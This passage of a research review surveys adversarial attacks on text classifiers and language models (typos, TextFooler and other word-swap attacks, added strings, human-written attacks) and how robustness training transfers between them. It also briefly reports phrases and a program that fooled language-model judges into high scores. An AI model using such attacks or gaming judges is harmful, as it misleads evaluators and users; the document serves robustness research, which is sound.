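BERT and most later models divide text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", a single token. The misspelling "youneg" becomes two tokens, "you" and "neg", neither of which has anything to do with age. A synonym swap replaces one familiar token with another, but this typo replaces it with two misleading ones. Training on synonyms therefore gives the model no direct practice at recovering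 "young" from "you" and "neg".

In *Adv-BERT* (2020), one typo in the most informative word of each film-review sentence lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%. A typo in a random word lowered it only to 86.1%.

Such results don't separate the effect of the tokeniser, the program that divides the text, from that of the rest of the model. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models with about a billion parameters each that differed only in their tokenisers. They tested the models in five languages on simple questions that most of them could answer, and on altered versions of the same questions. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost, as a percentage of its original accuracy. The first three result columns are for English.

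| Tokeniser | Spelling and grammar errors | Typos and other noise | Styled characters | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 4 | 14 | 53 | 22 |
| TokenMonster | 8 | 10 | 51 | 17 |
| XGLM | 10 | 12 | 11 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2 | 11 | 15 | 59 | 26 |
| Average of all 14 | 11 | 15 | 53 | 24 |

ByT5's tokeniser splits text into bytes, so a typo changes only a few tokens. ByT5 did best on spelling and grammar errors but was barely better than average on English typos and other noise. XGLM has an advantage on styled characters because they are converted to ordinary letters before the model processes them. Like meanChar's average, this conversion builds in one invariance but loses something else, in this case the tokeniser's ability to represent styled characters.

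Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with the Llama-3.2 tokeniser. The average loss was 26% at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters and 22% at 7 billion, so it varied less than it did between tokenisers, where it ranged from 17% to 27%. They conclude that the tokeniser matters more than size for this kind of robustness. However, none of their models had any robustness training, so the results help explain why typos do damage but not how robustness to one kind of rewording carries over to others. Tokenisation is also a poor explanation for the weak transfer between A2T and TextFooler, since both attacks replace whole words with other real words.

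Another approach changes how the model represents letters. Wang and colleagues gave a French translation model vectors based on pictures of the printed letters instead of arbitrary codes, so that similar-looking letters have similar vectors. With no noise in training, this raised the score on natural errors from 28.9 to 33.1 and hardly changed the score on clean text. After training on four kinds of noise, the model with letter shapes did worse than the ordinary one on both clean text (49.7 against 57.4) and natural errors (42.7 against 48.7).

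The translation model did better when the test contained two or three times as much artificial noise as the training data. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of broader robustness. But the model's score rose from 42.3 to 47.4 when the noise doubled. A translation model should not improve as its input gets noisier, so something other than robustness probably affected these scores.

### When training fails to find a solution

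The meanChar experiments suggest that training itself can go wrong. meanChar represents a scrambled word and its clean version identically, so training on scrambles and keyboard typos amounts to training on clean text and typos. This should be easier than training on typos alone. Adding scrambles to the typo training raised the score on scrambled text from 10.0 to 26.6 in German but lowered it from 31.9 to 13.6 in French. The design was the same in both languages, so a fixed limit on what meanChar can represent does not explain the difference.

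Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) studied this problem more directly in language models. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, they trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, each with several human-written phrasings of its instructions. They then tested the models on 11 datasets from kinds of task not in the training data. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the model's answer matches the expected one.

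The way examples were grouped during training clearly affected the scores. On the smaller, 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score with the worst phrasing of each task was 0.210 after training on a single phrasing per dataset. Training on all the phrasings in random order raised it to 0.310. Using one phrasing per update raised it to 0.363, and putting every phrasing of an example into the same update raised it to 0.379. The last three methods used the same network and the same phrasings, so the network was capable of scoring higher than it did with random ordering.

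Sadrieh and Štefánik trace the differences to conflicting updates. When they calculated the update for each phrasing separately, the updates for at least two phrasings went in opposite directions on 57% to 64% of the model's parameters. They recommend using one phrasing per update to avoid this conflict. But on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the method that mixed phrasings had the best worst-case score, so more conflict does not always mean less robustness. With the best phrasing, that method scored 0.608, compared with 0.629 for single-phrasing training.

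Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tried to resolve the conflicts between phrasings. For each parameter, one of his methods finds the direction of change that most phrasings produce and averages only the updates in that direction. In models with all parameters trainable, his methods nearly halved the variation in each example's score across phrasings, with little loss of accuracy. This is the best evidence here that ordinary training misses solutions the network can represent, though he tested fixed phrasings of instructions, not attacks that search for a model's errors.

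### Model size and added strings

The largest study of size and transfer, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), used a different kind of attack, which added a short string to the text and left the original words unchanged. The researchers turned the Pythia family of language models into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and did the same with Qwen2.5, a newer family. The tasks included recognising spam and judging film reviews. One attack tried random strings, and two others searched for strings that would change the model's answer.

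Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one with 124 million. Size made less difference in Qwen2.5. Howe and colleagues suspect this is partly because Qwen2.5 was pretrained on far more data, roughly 18 trillion tokens compared with Pythia's 300 billion. On AdvGLUE, the base model also mattered more than robustness training, since DeBERTa outscored every RoBERTa model trained for robustness.

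Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds, adding new attacked examples each time. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. The table shows how well the protection carried over.

| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong search, string at the end | Weaker search, string at the end | Protection carried over at every size, with no advantage for larger models |
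| Strong search, string at the end | Same search, string 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of the protection; small ones gained slowly or stopped improving |
| Strong search, string at the end | Same search, string at the start | No size reliably carried the protection over |
| Random strings at the end | Strong search, string at the end | Small models gained more than large ones |

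The result for strings near the end is the clearest evidence that a small model can limit transfer, but transfer also depends on the task. Even in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, protection carried over to the new position on spam, though not on a harder task based on people's preferences between answers.

The failure with strings at the start of the text resembles what Wang and Bansal found when they moved a distracting sentence to the beginning. Models with billions of parameters still failed in this way, which favours the artefact explanation over a shortage of capacity. Pythia's design may also contribute, because it processes text from left to right. A string at the end leaves the model's representations of all the earlier words unchanged, while a string at the start can change all of them. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once for each model because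 it was expensive.

Training on random strings cut the strong attack's success against small models from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suggest that small models use simple rules to recognise attacks, so examples of any unexpected ending help them, while larger models need harder examples. The number of rounds may also matter, since the smallest models had up to 250 rounds of training on random strings and the largest had five.

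### How far added strings resemble rewording

An added string is closer to a distracting sentence than to a paraphrase, because the original words are still there and the model only has to ignore the rest. If someone changes "delights" to "joys", the model must recognise that the new word supports the same answer, which it doesn't learn to do by learning to ignore added strings.

Howe and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about size and transfer in general than about synonyms or paraphrases. They make it plausible that larger models' protection would extend to slightly different rewordings, but when the words themselves change, the limits could differ from the ones Howe and colleagues found.

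### Larger models and reworded questions

Studies disagree about how model size affects sensitivity to wording. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models generally gave more consistent answers to paraphrased questions, though a smaller model with special training matched much larger ones. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters and found no reliable link between size and the gap between a model's best and worst prompt. Sadrieh cites an earlier measurement in which the spread across prompts was slightly larger for Llama 2 70B than for Llama 2 7B.

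*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that accuracy and consistency across rewordings rose together among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.79. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a model that gets nearly every question right has little room to be inconsistent. But *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changes to words lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025 and one of the most capable models, about as much as that of openly available models.

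These studies measure sensitivity without training the models against a particular change. Sadrieh and Štefánik's experiment is more relevant because it compares the effect of such training at two model sizes. The table shows the scores for the worst phrasing and the gap between the best and worst phrasings, after training on either one phrasing per dataset or many in random order.

| Model | Worst, one phrasing | Worst, many | Gap, one phrasing | Gap, many |
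|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.308 | 0.406 | 0.310 | 0.226 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.210 | 0.310 | 0.419 | 0.313 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.416 | 0.485 | 0.337 | 0.285 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.519 | 0.458 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

Training on varied phrasings helped the small models most and lowered the larger Llama model's score on its worst phrasing. If small models lacked the capacity to learn from varied phrasings, one would expect the opposite. However, Sadrieh and Štefánik trained all the parameters of the small models but only a small set of added parameters in the large ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. The larger Llama also started from a much higher score, so it had less room to improve.

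More variety in training seems to help with new phrasings. In *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), models trained on more prompt formats generally gave more consistent answers across formats held out of training. The held-out formats were still the same kind of change as those used in training, so this does not test whether, for example, training on typos helps with paraphrases.

Liu and colleagues come closest to such a test. They mostly trained and tested models on the same level of change to the instructions, whether to letters, words or whole sentences. But for one model, StarCoderBase with 1 billion parameters, they published the percentage of programming problems solved for every combination of training and test level.

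| Changes in the test | Trained on clean text | On letter changes | On word changes | On sentence changes | On all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Letters | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Words | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
| Sentences | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |

Training on letter changes raised the score on altered letters by 1.3 points but lowered it by 3.2 on altered words and 2.3 on altered sentences. Training on word changes lowered the score even on altered words. Liu and colleagues give more weight to the share of its clean score that a model loses on altered text, and by that measure training on word changes looks very successful. The model trained this way lost 1.8% of its clean score on altered sentences, compared with 11.3% for the model trained on clean text. But training on word changes had also lowered the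 clean score from 21.3% to 17.1%, and the model solved fewer of the altered problems than the one trained on clean text. The test has only 161 problems, so a difference of one point is less than two problems.

This was the smallest model in the study, and Liu and colleagues give no such table for the larger ones. A comparison by size would also need to account for other differences, such as numerical precision. After training on clean text, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama lost 28% of its score to altered instructions at one precision and 17% at another.

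## The view that faulty test examples exaggerated the failure

Many attacks that counted as successful had changed the meaning of the text. If an attack turns praise into criticism and a classifier switches from positive to negative, the classifier is right, but the switch still counts as a failure. Enough of these errors could make robustness training and its transfer look weaker than they were. Studies with human readers found that invalid examples were common, especially when a masked language model chose the words. These examples weaken some of the evidence on word substitution, but they cannot explain why most of the protection against a misleading sentence disappeared when the same sentence moved to the start of the passage.

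### Human ratings and a stricter TextFooler

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label people give it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested that claim and sorted the requirements for an adversarial example into four kinds.

| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it |
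|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | No new grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | Few characters differ | Heavy misspelling of several words |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect a change | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

People then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that an attack's changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues set the pass mark at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, which evolves a population of altered texts, averaged 2.70. TextFooler once turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's classification changed to negative, and many readers would also judge the new text negative. Earlier studies often asked whether two texts were similar, and Morris and colleagues argue that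 people may say yes because only a few words differ.

They next built a stricter version of TextFooler. It raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 and added a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to about 4, and the success rates against BERT fell sharply.

| Attack | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
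|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Stricter version | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |

A weak search explains little of this fall, because GeneticAttack's much slower search reached only 12.0% on MR under the same limits. Some of the lost successes may still have been valid, because strict thresholds also exclude good swaps. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) found that raters accepted some swaps that scored below such thresholds.

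Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, which lets the text drift far from the original in small steps. When they made the attack compare every version with the original, at the same thresholds, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

### Whether the substitutes are synonyms

WordNet groups synonyms by sense, but PWWS does not check which sense a word has in the text. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend", which fits, and "urge", which belongs to another sense. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS had made in news items. Only 20% used a synonym of the right sense, while 75% used one of a different sense.

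Other sources contained even fewer synonyms. The table shows the average make-up of 30 candidates for a word.

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym-adjusted word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

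Attacks use filters to discard bad candidates, but sentence-similarity scores hardly distinguished synonyms from antonyms. Even substituting random common words usually left the similarity above 0.80, and many attacks set their cutoff at about 0.85 or lower. The grammar checker in the stricter TextFooler also missed most wrong verb forms, which that attack often introduced. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker reported only 0.97 errors.

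These figures measure whether the substituted words are synonyms, which is a stricter standard than whether the label still holds. Replacing "recommend" with "urge", for example, does not change a news item's label from business to sport.

### Changed meanings and changed labels

The most extreme estimate of invalid examples comes from Hauser and colleagues, who put it at 96% to 99%. They showed crowd workers single swaps in a short stretch of text and asked whether the meaning survived. A swap passed if its average rating was above 5 out of 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree", and an attack was valid only if every swap in it passed. If a share q of swaps passes and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then

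share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) · q^i

For TextFooler q was 0.24, so an attack with two swaps would be valid 5.8% of the time and one with three swaps 1.4%.

The formula assumes that whether one swap is good doesn't depend on whether the others are. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate generous, because readers judge several changes together more harshly than one. But some texts may be easier to reword than others. If 24% of texts received only good swaps and the rest only bad ones, 24% of attacks would be valid no matter how many words they changed.

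In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked a question closer to the definition used here. They had 378 people label short reviews, some altered by attacks, as positive or negative. The table shows their results alongside those of Hauser and colleagues, in percent.

| Attack | Single swaps that kept the meaning | Estimated attacks with only such swaps | Altered reviews given the original label |
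|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24 | About 4 | 85.9 |
| PWWS | 13 | Slightly under 4 | 74.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 7 | Under 2 | 71.1 |
| BAE | 3 | About 1 | 55.4 |

People gave unaltered reviews the expected label 88.8% of the time. They did so almost as often for TextFooler's examples, but little more often than chance for BAE's. The two studies rank the attacks in the same order but differ on how faulty the examples are, because a review can remain clearly favourable after several clumsy word swaps. The labels are the better guide when judging transfer between sentiment classifiers. Judged by them, the objection is serious for attacks that use a masked language model and fairly weak for TextFooler. They don't show whether it holds for SNLI, where one word can change the answer.

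### How invalid examples affect a transfer figure

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80 of 100 texts, and in 30 of those cases it changed the correct answer. After robustness training it succeeds on 55. The success rate has fallen by 25 points, or 31%. If the model still gives the new, correct answer on the 30 invalid texts, its real failures fell from 50 to 25, which is half. With S₀ and S₁ for the successes before and after training, and I for the invalid ones, the real reduction is

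(S₀ − S₁) ÷ (S₀ − I)

The transfer ratio, by contrast, divides one fall in attack success by another, so a constant number of invalid examples cancels out. The ratio is inaccurate when training on attack B also teaches the model to ignore B's changes of meaning, as in this invented case.

| Training | Counted successes of B | Invalid | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 30 | 50 |
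| On attack A | 65 | 30 | 35 |
| On attack B | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The measured ratio is 15 ÷ 50 = 0.30, but the ratio for real failures is 15 ÷ 30 = 0.50. Part of B's apparent advantage comes from wrong answers that the test counts as correct.

This could have happened with A2T-MLM. If half the gain from training on it was spurious, the true median transfer ratio in Yoo and Qi's experiments could be nearer a half than the reported quarter or so. The lowest ratio, 0.03 on SNLI, would still be low, since about 94% of the direct gain would have to be spurious for it to reach 0.5.

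That calculation assumes A2T training left the number of invalid successes unchanged. A model that reads more accurately could change its answer on more of the faulty examples and so look less robust. Yoo and Qi suspect that this is why A2T-MLM succeeded more often against ordinary RoBERTa than against ordinary BERT on all four datasets, even though RoBERTa generally generalises better.

For TextFooler, the stricter version's success rates give a rough lower estimate of the real failures. On MR, A2T training cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT by 1.0 point, while the stricter version's success rate was 10.6%. Even if only those 10.6 points were real failures, the training would have removed less than a tenth of them, so transfer was weak even under this very unfavourable assumption. On SNLI, the training cut TextFooler's success rate by 5.3 points, and the stricter version's was only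 7.2%. The training might therefore have removed most of the real failures on SNLI, and bad examples could largely explain why transfer looked weak there.

### Cross-tests with filtered attacks

A better approach is to remove bad swaps while the attack is running and measure transfer afterwards. Hauser and colleagues came close to this by making PWWS and BERT-Attack use only substitutes with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word. This alone cut the success rate on AG News from 65.0% to 16.4% for PWWS and from 79.4% to 20.7% for BERT-Attack. They then trained BERT on either TextFooler's examples or texts in which they had replaced important words with random neighbours from the same vector space, and attacked it. The table gives success rates (%).

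| Data | Training | TextFooler | PWWS, filtered | BERT-Attack, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Ordinary | 85.0 | 16.4 | 20.7 |
| AG News | TextFooler examples | 56.2 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| AG News | Random neighbours | 52.4 | 10.7 | 18.6 |
| Yelp | Ordinary | 90.5 | 33.3 | 49.5 |
| Yelp | TextFooler examples | 95.1 | 33.1 | 47.6 |
| Yelp | Random neighbours | 29.8 | 10.5 | 16.5 |

On Yelp, training on random neighbours cut the success of all three attacks by about two thirds. Such even protection would be expected if faulty test examples had made transfer look weaker than it was, but the coverage view also predicts it, because the filter confined the attacks to the kind of swap used in training. Protection was uneven on AG News, where training on TextFooler's examples cut TextFooler's own success by 34%, PWWS's by 24% and BERT-Attack's by 16%.

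Hauser and colleagues' claim that BERT is robust also depends on a second step, which classifies several randomly reworded copies of each text and combines the results. This step brought every attack success rate below 5%, but they applied it after the attacks had finished, so the attacks never searched for texts that the whole system would misclassify.

### Wrong labels in training

A2T-MLM training lowered accuracy on clean text, possibly because examples with a new meaning but the old label taught the model to ignore real differences. It also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar data. When trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB, BERT scored 88.3% after ordinary training, 89.2% after A2T and 85.0% after A2T-MLM. Yoo and Qi attribute such losses to "false positive adversarial examples", in which the masked language model has changed the meaning. Retraining without the examples that people reject would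 show how much of the loss comes from wrong labels.

Morris and colleagues tried something similar on MR. Training on TextFooler's 7,382 examples slightly lowered BERT's clean accuracy, while training on the stricter attack's 825 examples slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. Cleaner labels were therefore not enough, though 825 examples may have been too few to help.

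Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured the insensitivity directly. Their antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its old answer. They used MNLI and left out the pairs whose correct answer was least likely to change after the replacement. The table gives success rates (%).

| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
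|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| Balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonyms but made both models worse at noticing antonyms. Its synonyms came from ordinary word vectors, which can place opposites close together, so some of its training texts may have had wrong labels. A2T's tighter limits avoided the problem almost entirely. The balanced method, which pulls a text's representation towards its synonym version and pushes it away from its antonym version, improved both scores, but it gave BERT only 42% of SAFER's protection against synonyms.

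### Failures with undisputed labels

Wang and Bansal's distractor experiment is the strongest reply to the objection. The model trained on AddSent lost 27.6 points of F1 when the distractor sentences appeared at the beginning of a passage instead of the end. Faulty labels did not cause that loss, because crowd workers had checked the sentences and moving them does not change the answers to the questions.

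Typing errors also support the reply, but less uniformly. In their work on automatic robustness evaluation, Chen and colleagues found that annotators accepted only 31.5% of examples from a typo attack, compared with 25.5% for context-based swaps and 20.0% for synonyms. Their standard for validity covers meaning as well as labels, and they list a review beginning "I lve the way that it took cances" as invalid, though its verdict is easy to read. Fully scrambled words are more doubtful as test examples, since people might not recognise "iones" as "noise" either. Belinkov and Bisk's natural errors are the safest case because people made them, and training on scrambles and keyboard typos barely improved French translation of text containing those errors.

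AdvGLUE's labels are fairly reliable because people screened its examples. But its scores don't measure transfer from one attack to another, so the benchmark does little to answer the view that faulty test examples exaggerated the failure.

The list-based defences fall in between. In Li and colleagues' test, training on the attacker's list may have taught the models to ignore the bad synonyms on it. That would inflate the full gain, so the share that remained without the list, 25% to 65%, would look too small. But news topics seldom depend on one word, so this error was probably modest.

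### Language models as judges

Careful attack settings can produce mostly valid examples. *PromptRobust* (2023) tuned its prompt attacks and had five volunteers check a sample of 100. They accepted at least 85% of the prompts for each type of attack they reviewed. Human checks are too slow for the thousands of examples in a full cross-test, so researchers have begun to use language models as well. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) had both people and GPT-4 rate its word swaps, and both preferred them to those of earlier attacks. This agreement does not show that GPT-4 can tell whether a particular swap changed the label, which it would need to do to correct a success rate.

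Such judges can also be fooled. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes phrases that raise a text's score without improving it, and a program that got high ratings by giving the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. The risk is greatest if the judge filters candidates during the search, because the attack will then tend to find the judge's mistakes. The stricter TextFooler similarly found verb errors that its grammar checker missed. If the judge scores only the finished examples, the attack gets no such feedback, and people can check a sample of the judge's decisions.

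## From automatic attacks to human rewording and paraphrase

When people reword a sentence, they reorder it, change its tone, leave out what a listener can infer, or start again. They seldom replace its words one at a time. Training on automatic changes has given models little protection against human rewording. Adding word-substitution attacks to the training data did not reliably help a classifier with text that people had written to fool it, and training translation models on letter changes barely helped them with human rewordings. Training on paraphrases sometimes also helped against word swaps. Language models trained on many phrasings of an instruction usually perform better on new phrasings, but their scores still vary widely between phrasings.

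### Attacks written by people

*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) used ANLI, a set of human-written sentence pairs that also supplied part of AdvGLUE. To build ANLI, people read a premise and wrote a hypothesis that the current model would misjudge. ANLI's creators then trained a stronger model and repeated the exercise, for three rounds in all. Sinha and colleagues trained BERT-Large on ordinary sentence pairs and the 16,900 examples from round 1, and used rounds 2 and 3 to represent future attacks.

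They then added generated examples to the training data. TextFooler and BERT-Attack swapped words in the round 1 examples, and a network called CT-GAN generated new text from the premises. Two other methods used T5, a language model about as good at this task as BERT-Large, to imitate the human attackers.

- **Direct imitation** trains T5 on the human attacks to write a hypothesis for a given premise and label.
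- **ICE** (imitation and controlled exploration) adds a small classifier that nudges each new word towards the intended label. In practice it remixes earlier attacks. From statements about the population of Nassau County and about the Crystal Mountain Resort, it produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016".

As a control, both methods also imitated ordinary sentence pairs. The table gives accuracy (%).

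| Examples added | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| CT-GAN | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Direct imitation of ordinary pairs | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| ICE on ordinary pairs | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| ICE on human attacks | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

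Imitating human attacks raised accuracy on round 2 from 32.5% to as much as 43.4% (with ICE) and on round 3 from 29.4% to as much as 40.2% (with direct imitation). Training on word swaps lowered accuracy on rounds 1 and 2 but raised it by one or two points on round 3, so the paper's claim that methods which ignore human attacks degrade robustness is slightly too strong. Still, both models trained on word swaps scored below 33% on the later rounds, about what guessing among the three labels would score. ICE's small gains from ordinary pairs may likewise reflect little more than a shift from systematic errors to guessing.

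Every row describes the same network, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why word swaps failed and imitations succeeded. Wrong labels explain only part of the difference. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each of three generators and found the label correct for 51% of TextFooler's examples, 39% of direct imitation's and 78% of ICE's. TextFooler's examples are near-copies of round 1 pairs, and a near-copy with a wrong label contradicts the original. This could account for the 20-point fall on round 1. But direct imitation produced more wrong labels than TextFooler and still helped in every round.

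The coverage view fits better, because TextFooler keeps the attacker's sentence and changes some of its words, whereas the imitations make new statements of the kind that attackers wrote. Predicting which examples will provide the right coverage is harder. TextFooler's examples were closer to the round 2 attacks than direct imitation's by an automatic measure of similarity, yet they were far less useful. Success rates were no better a guide to usefulness. Among correctly labelled examples, TextFooler's fooled the model trained on round 1 in 98% of cases, compared with 87% for direct imitation and 88% for ICE.

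Direct imitation still worked when its generator had learned from only 1,024 human attacks, with accuracies of 36.5% and 36.1% on the later rounds. When the generator had learned from only 100, accuracy fell below that of the model without added examples. But the classifier had trained on all 16,900 human attacks, so the experiment does not show that a thousand would be enough for the whole method.

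The results on hate speech are weaker. People attacked a series of RoBERTa classifiers, and Sinha and colleagues generated extra training examples from the round 2 attacks. The table gives AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random hateful text above a random harmless one.

| Examples added | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| TextFooler | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
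| BERT-Attack | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Direct imitation | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ICE | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Word swaps helped a little on round 2, possibly because people had written roughly half of that dataset by making small edits to other examples. The swaps did not help on the later rounds. ICE gained 0.02 on each later round, which is about the standard error over three training runs.

Neither dataset tests rewording in the strict sense. ANLI's attackers wrote new hypotheses, each with its own correct answer, and the hate-speech attackers also made small edits that reversed the correct label. A model whose answers never changed under paraphrase could still fail both tests. Sinha and colleagues also reused attacks written against other models instead of asking people to attack the newly trained ones. Training on the imitations lowered accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs.

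### Human rewording in translation

Machine translation offers a closer test, because a person can reword the source sentence in ways that leave its translation unchanged. Bremerman, Ren and May (2022) studied such rewordings in *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*. In Japanese, for example, "she returned the book to me" can have a polite or informal verb and a neutral or masculine word for "me". The examples came from the language-learning company Duolingo, which had collected an average of 300 acceptable translations for each English sentence. Bremerman and colleagues reversed the direction, so that hundreds of foreign sentences shared one English translation.

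The rewordings caused errors in M2M-100, a large translation model. The model correctly translated a Portuguese request beginning "por favor" as "Please don't wake her up now". When the request began with the rarer "por obséquio", the model produced "For obsession, don't wake her up now".

Bremerman and colleagues measured quality with BLEU and added a score for consistency. If n rewordings of a sentence produce groups of identical translations with sizes g₁, g₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, the score is

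(1/n) · (g₁ + g₂/2 + g₃/3 + …)

If 1,000 rewordings produce three different translations, 750, 200 and 50 times respectively, the score is about 0.87. A model that always produces the same translation scores 1, even if the translation is wrong.

They fine-tuned M2M-100 on the most common phrasing of each sentence, on ten human phrasings chosen at random, or on the most common phrasing plus nine automatically altered copies. In Hungarian and Portuguese, the altered copies had random changes to letters and capitalization. In Japanese, rules added particles for emphasis, swapped pronouns and dropped optional words to imitate human rewording. The table gives BLEU, followed by consistency as a percentage.

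| Fine-tuning data | Hungarian | Japanese | Portuguese | Hungarian, consistency | Japanese, consistency | Portuguese, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 44.6 | 49.5 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| Commonest phrasing | 52.7 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 60.6 | 60.0 | 47.3 |
| Commonest phrasing and automatic changes | 51.3 | 55.5 | 52.8 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 51.4 |
| Ten human phrasings | 65.9 | 65.2 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 72.3 |

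Bremerman and colleagues conclude that automatic changes bring some of the benefit of human ones, and that the Japanese rules came closest to matching them, but this holds only in comparison with the original M2M-100. Training on the most common phrasing alone did about as well, so most of the benefit came from practice on Duolingo's short sentences. Compared with that training, adding automatic changes lowered BLEU by 1.4 points in Hungarian and 0.3 in Japanese and raised it by 1.6 in Portuguese, while adding human phrasings raised it by 9.4 to 16.1 points. The transfer ratio from automatic to human rewording is between −0.11 and 0.10, using BLEU instead of success rates and the most common phrasing as the baseline.

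The failure in Japanese is more surprising because the rules were meant to produce natural rewordings. But they covered only a few patterns, and people also vary their verbs, nouns and sentence structure.

Protection also carried over weakly in the other direction. Models trained on human phrasings handled random letter changes in Hungarian and Portuguese slightly better than the original M2M-100, but this could again be because the sentences were familiar. They did worse than the original on noisy Japanese text from the internet, which differs from Duolingo's sentences in subject as well as style. On Duolingo's own sentences, training on ten human phrasings gave the best translations of each sentence's rarest phrasing, but training on the most common phrasing worked better when the test also used the most common phrasing.

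Fine-tuning on human phrasings in Hungarian, Japanese and Portuguese together raised BLEU from 45.5 to 68.5 in Korean and from 56.6 to 69.1 in Vietnamese, though the fine-tuning included neither language. Fine-tuning on automatic changes in the same three languages gave scores nearly as high, 65.3 in Korean and 66.2 in Vietnamese. Bremerman and colleagues give no result for fine-tuning on the most common phrasings in all three languages together, so it is unclear how much of either gain comes from robustness.

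### From paraphrases to word swaps

A paraphrase can change mainly a sentence's words or mainly its structure. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduced SCPN, one of AdvGLUE's attacks, which is designed to change the structure.

1. They took more than 50 million pairs of English sentences, each consisting of an original and a back-translation from Czech.
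2. A parser labelled the grammatical structure of both sentences.
3. A network learned to rewrite one sentence of a pair with the structure of the other.
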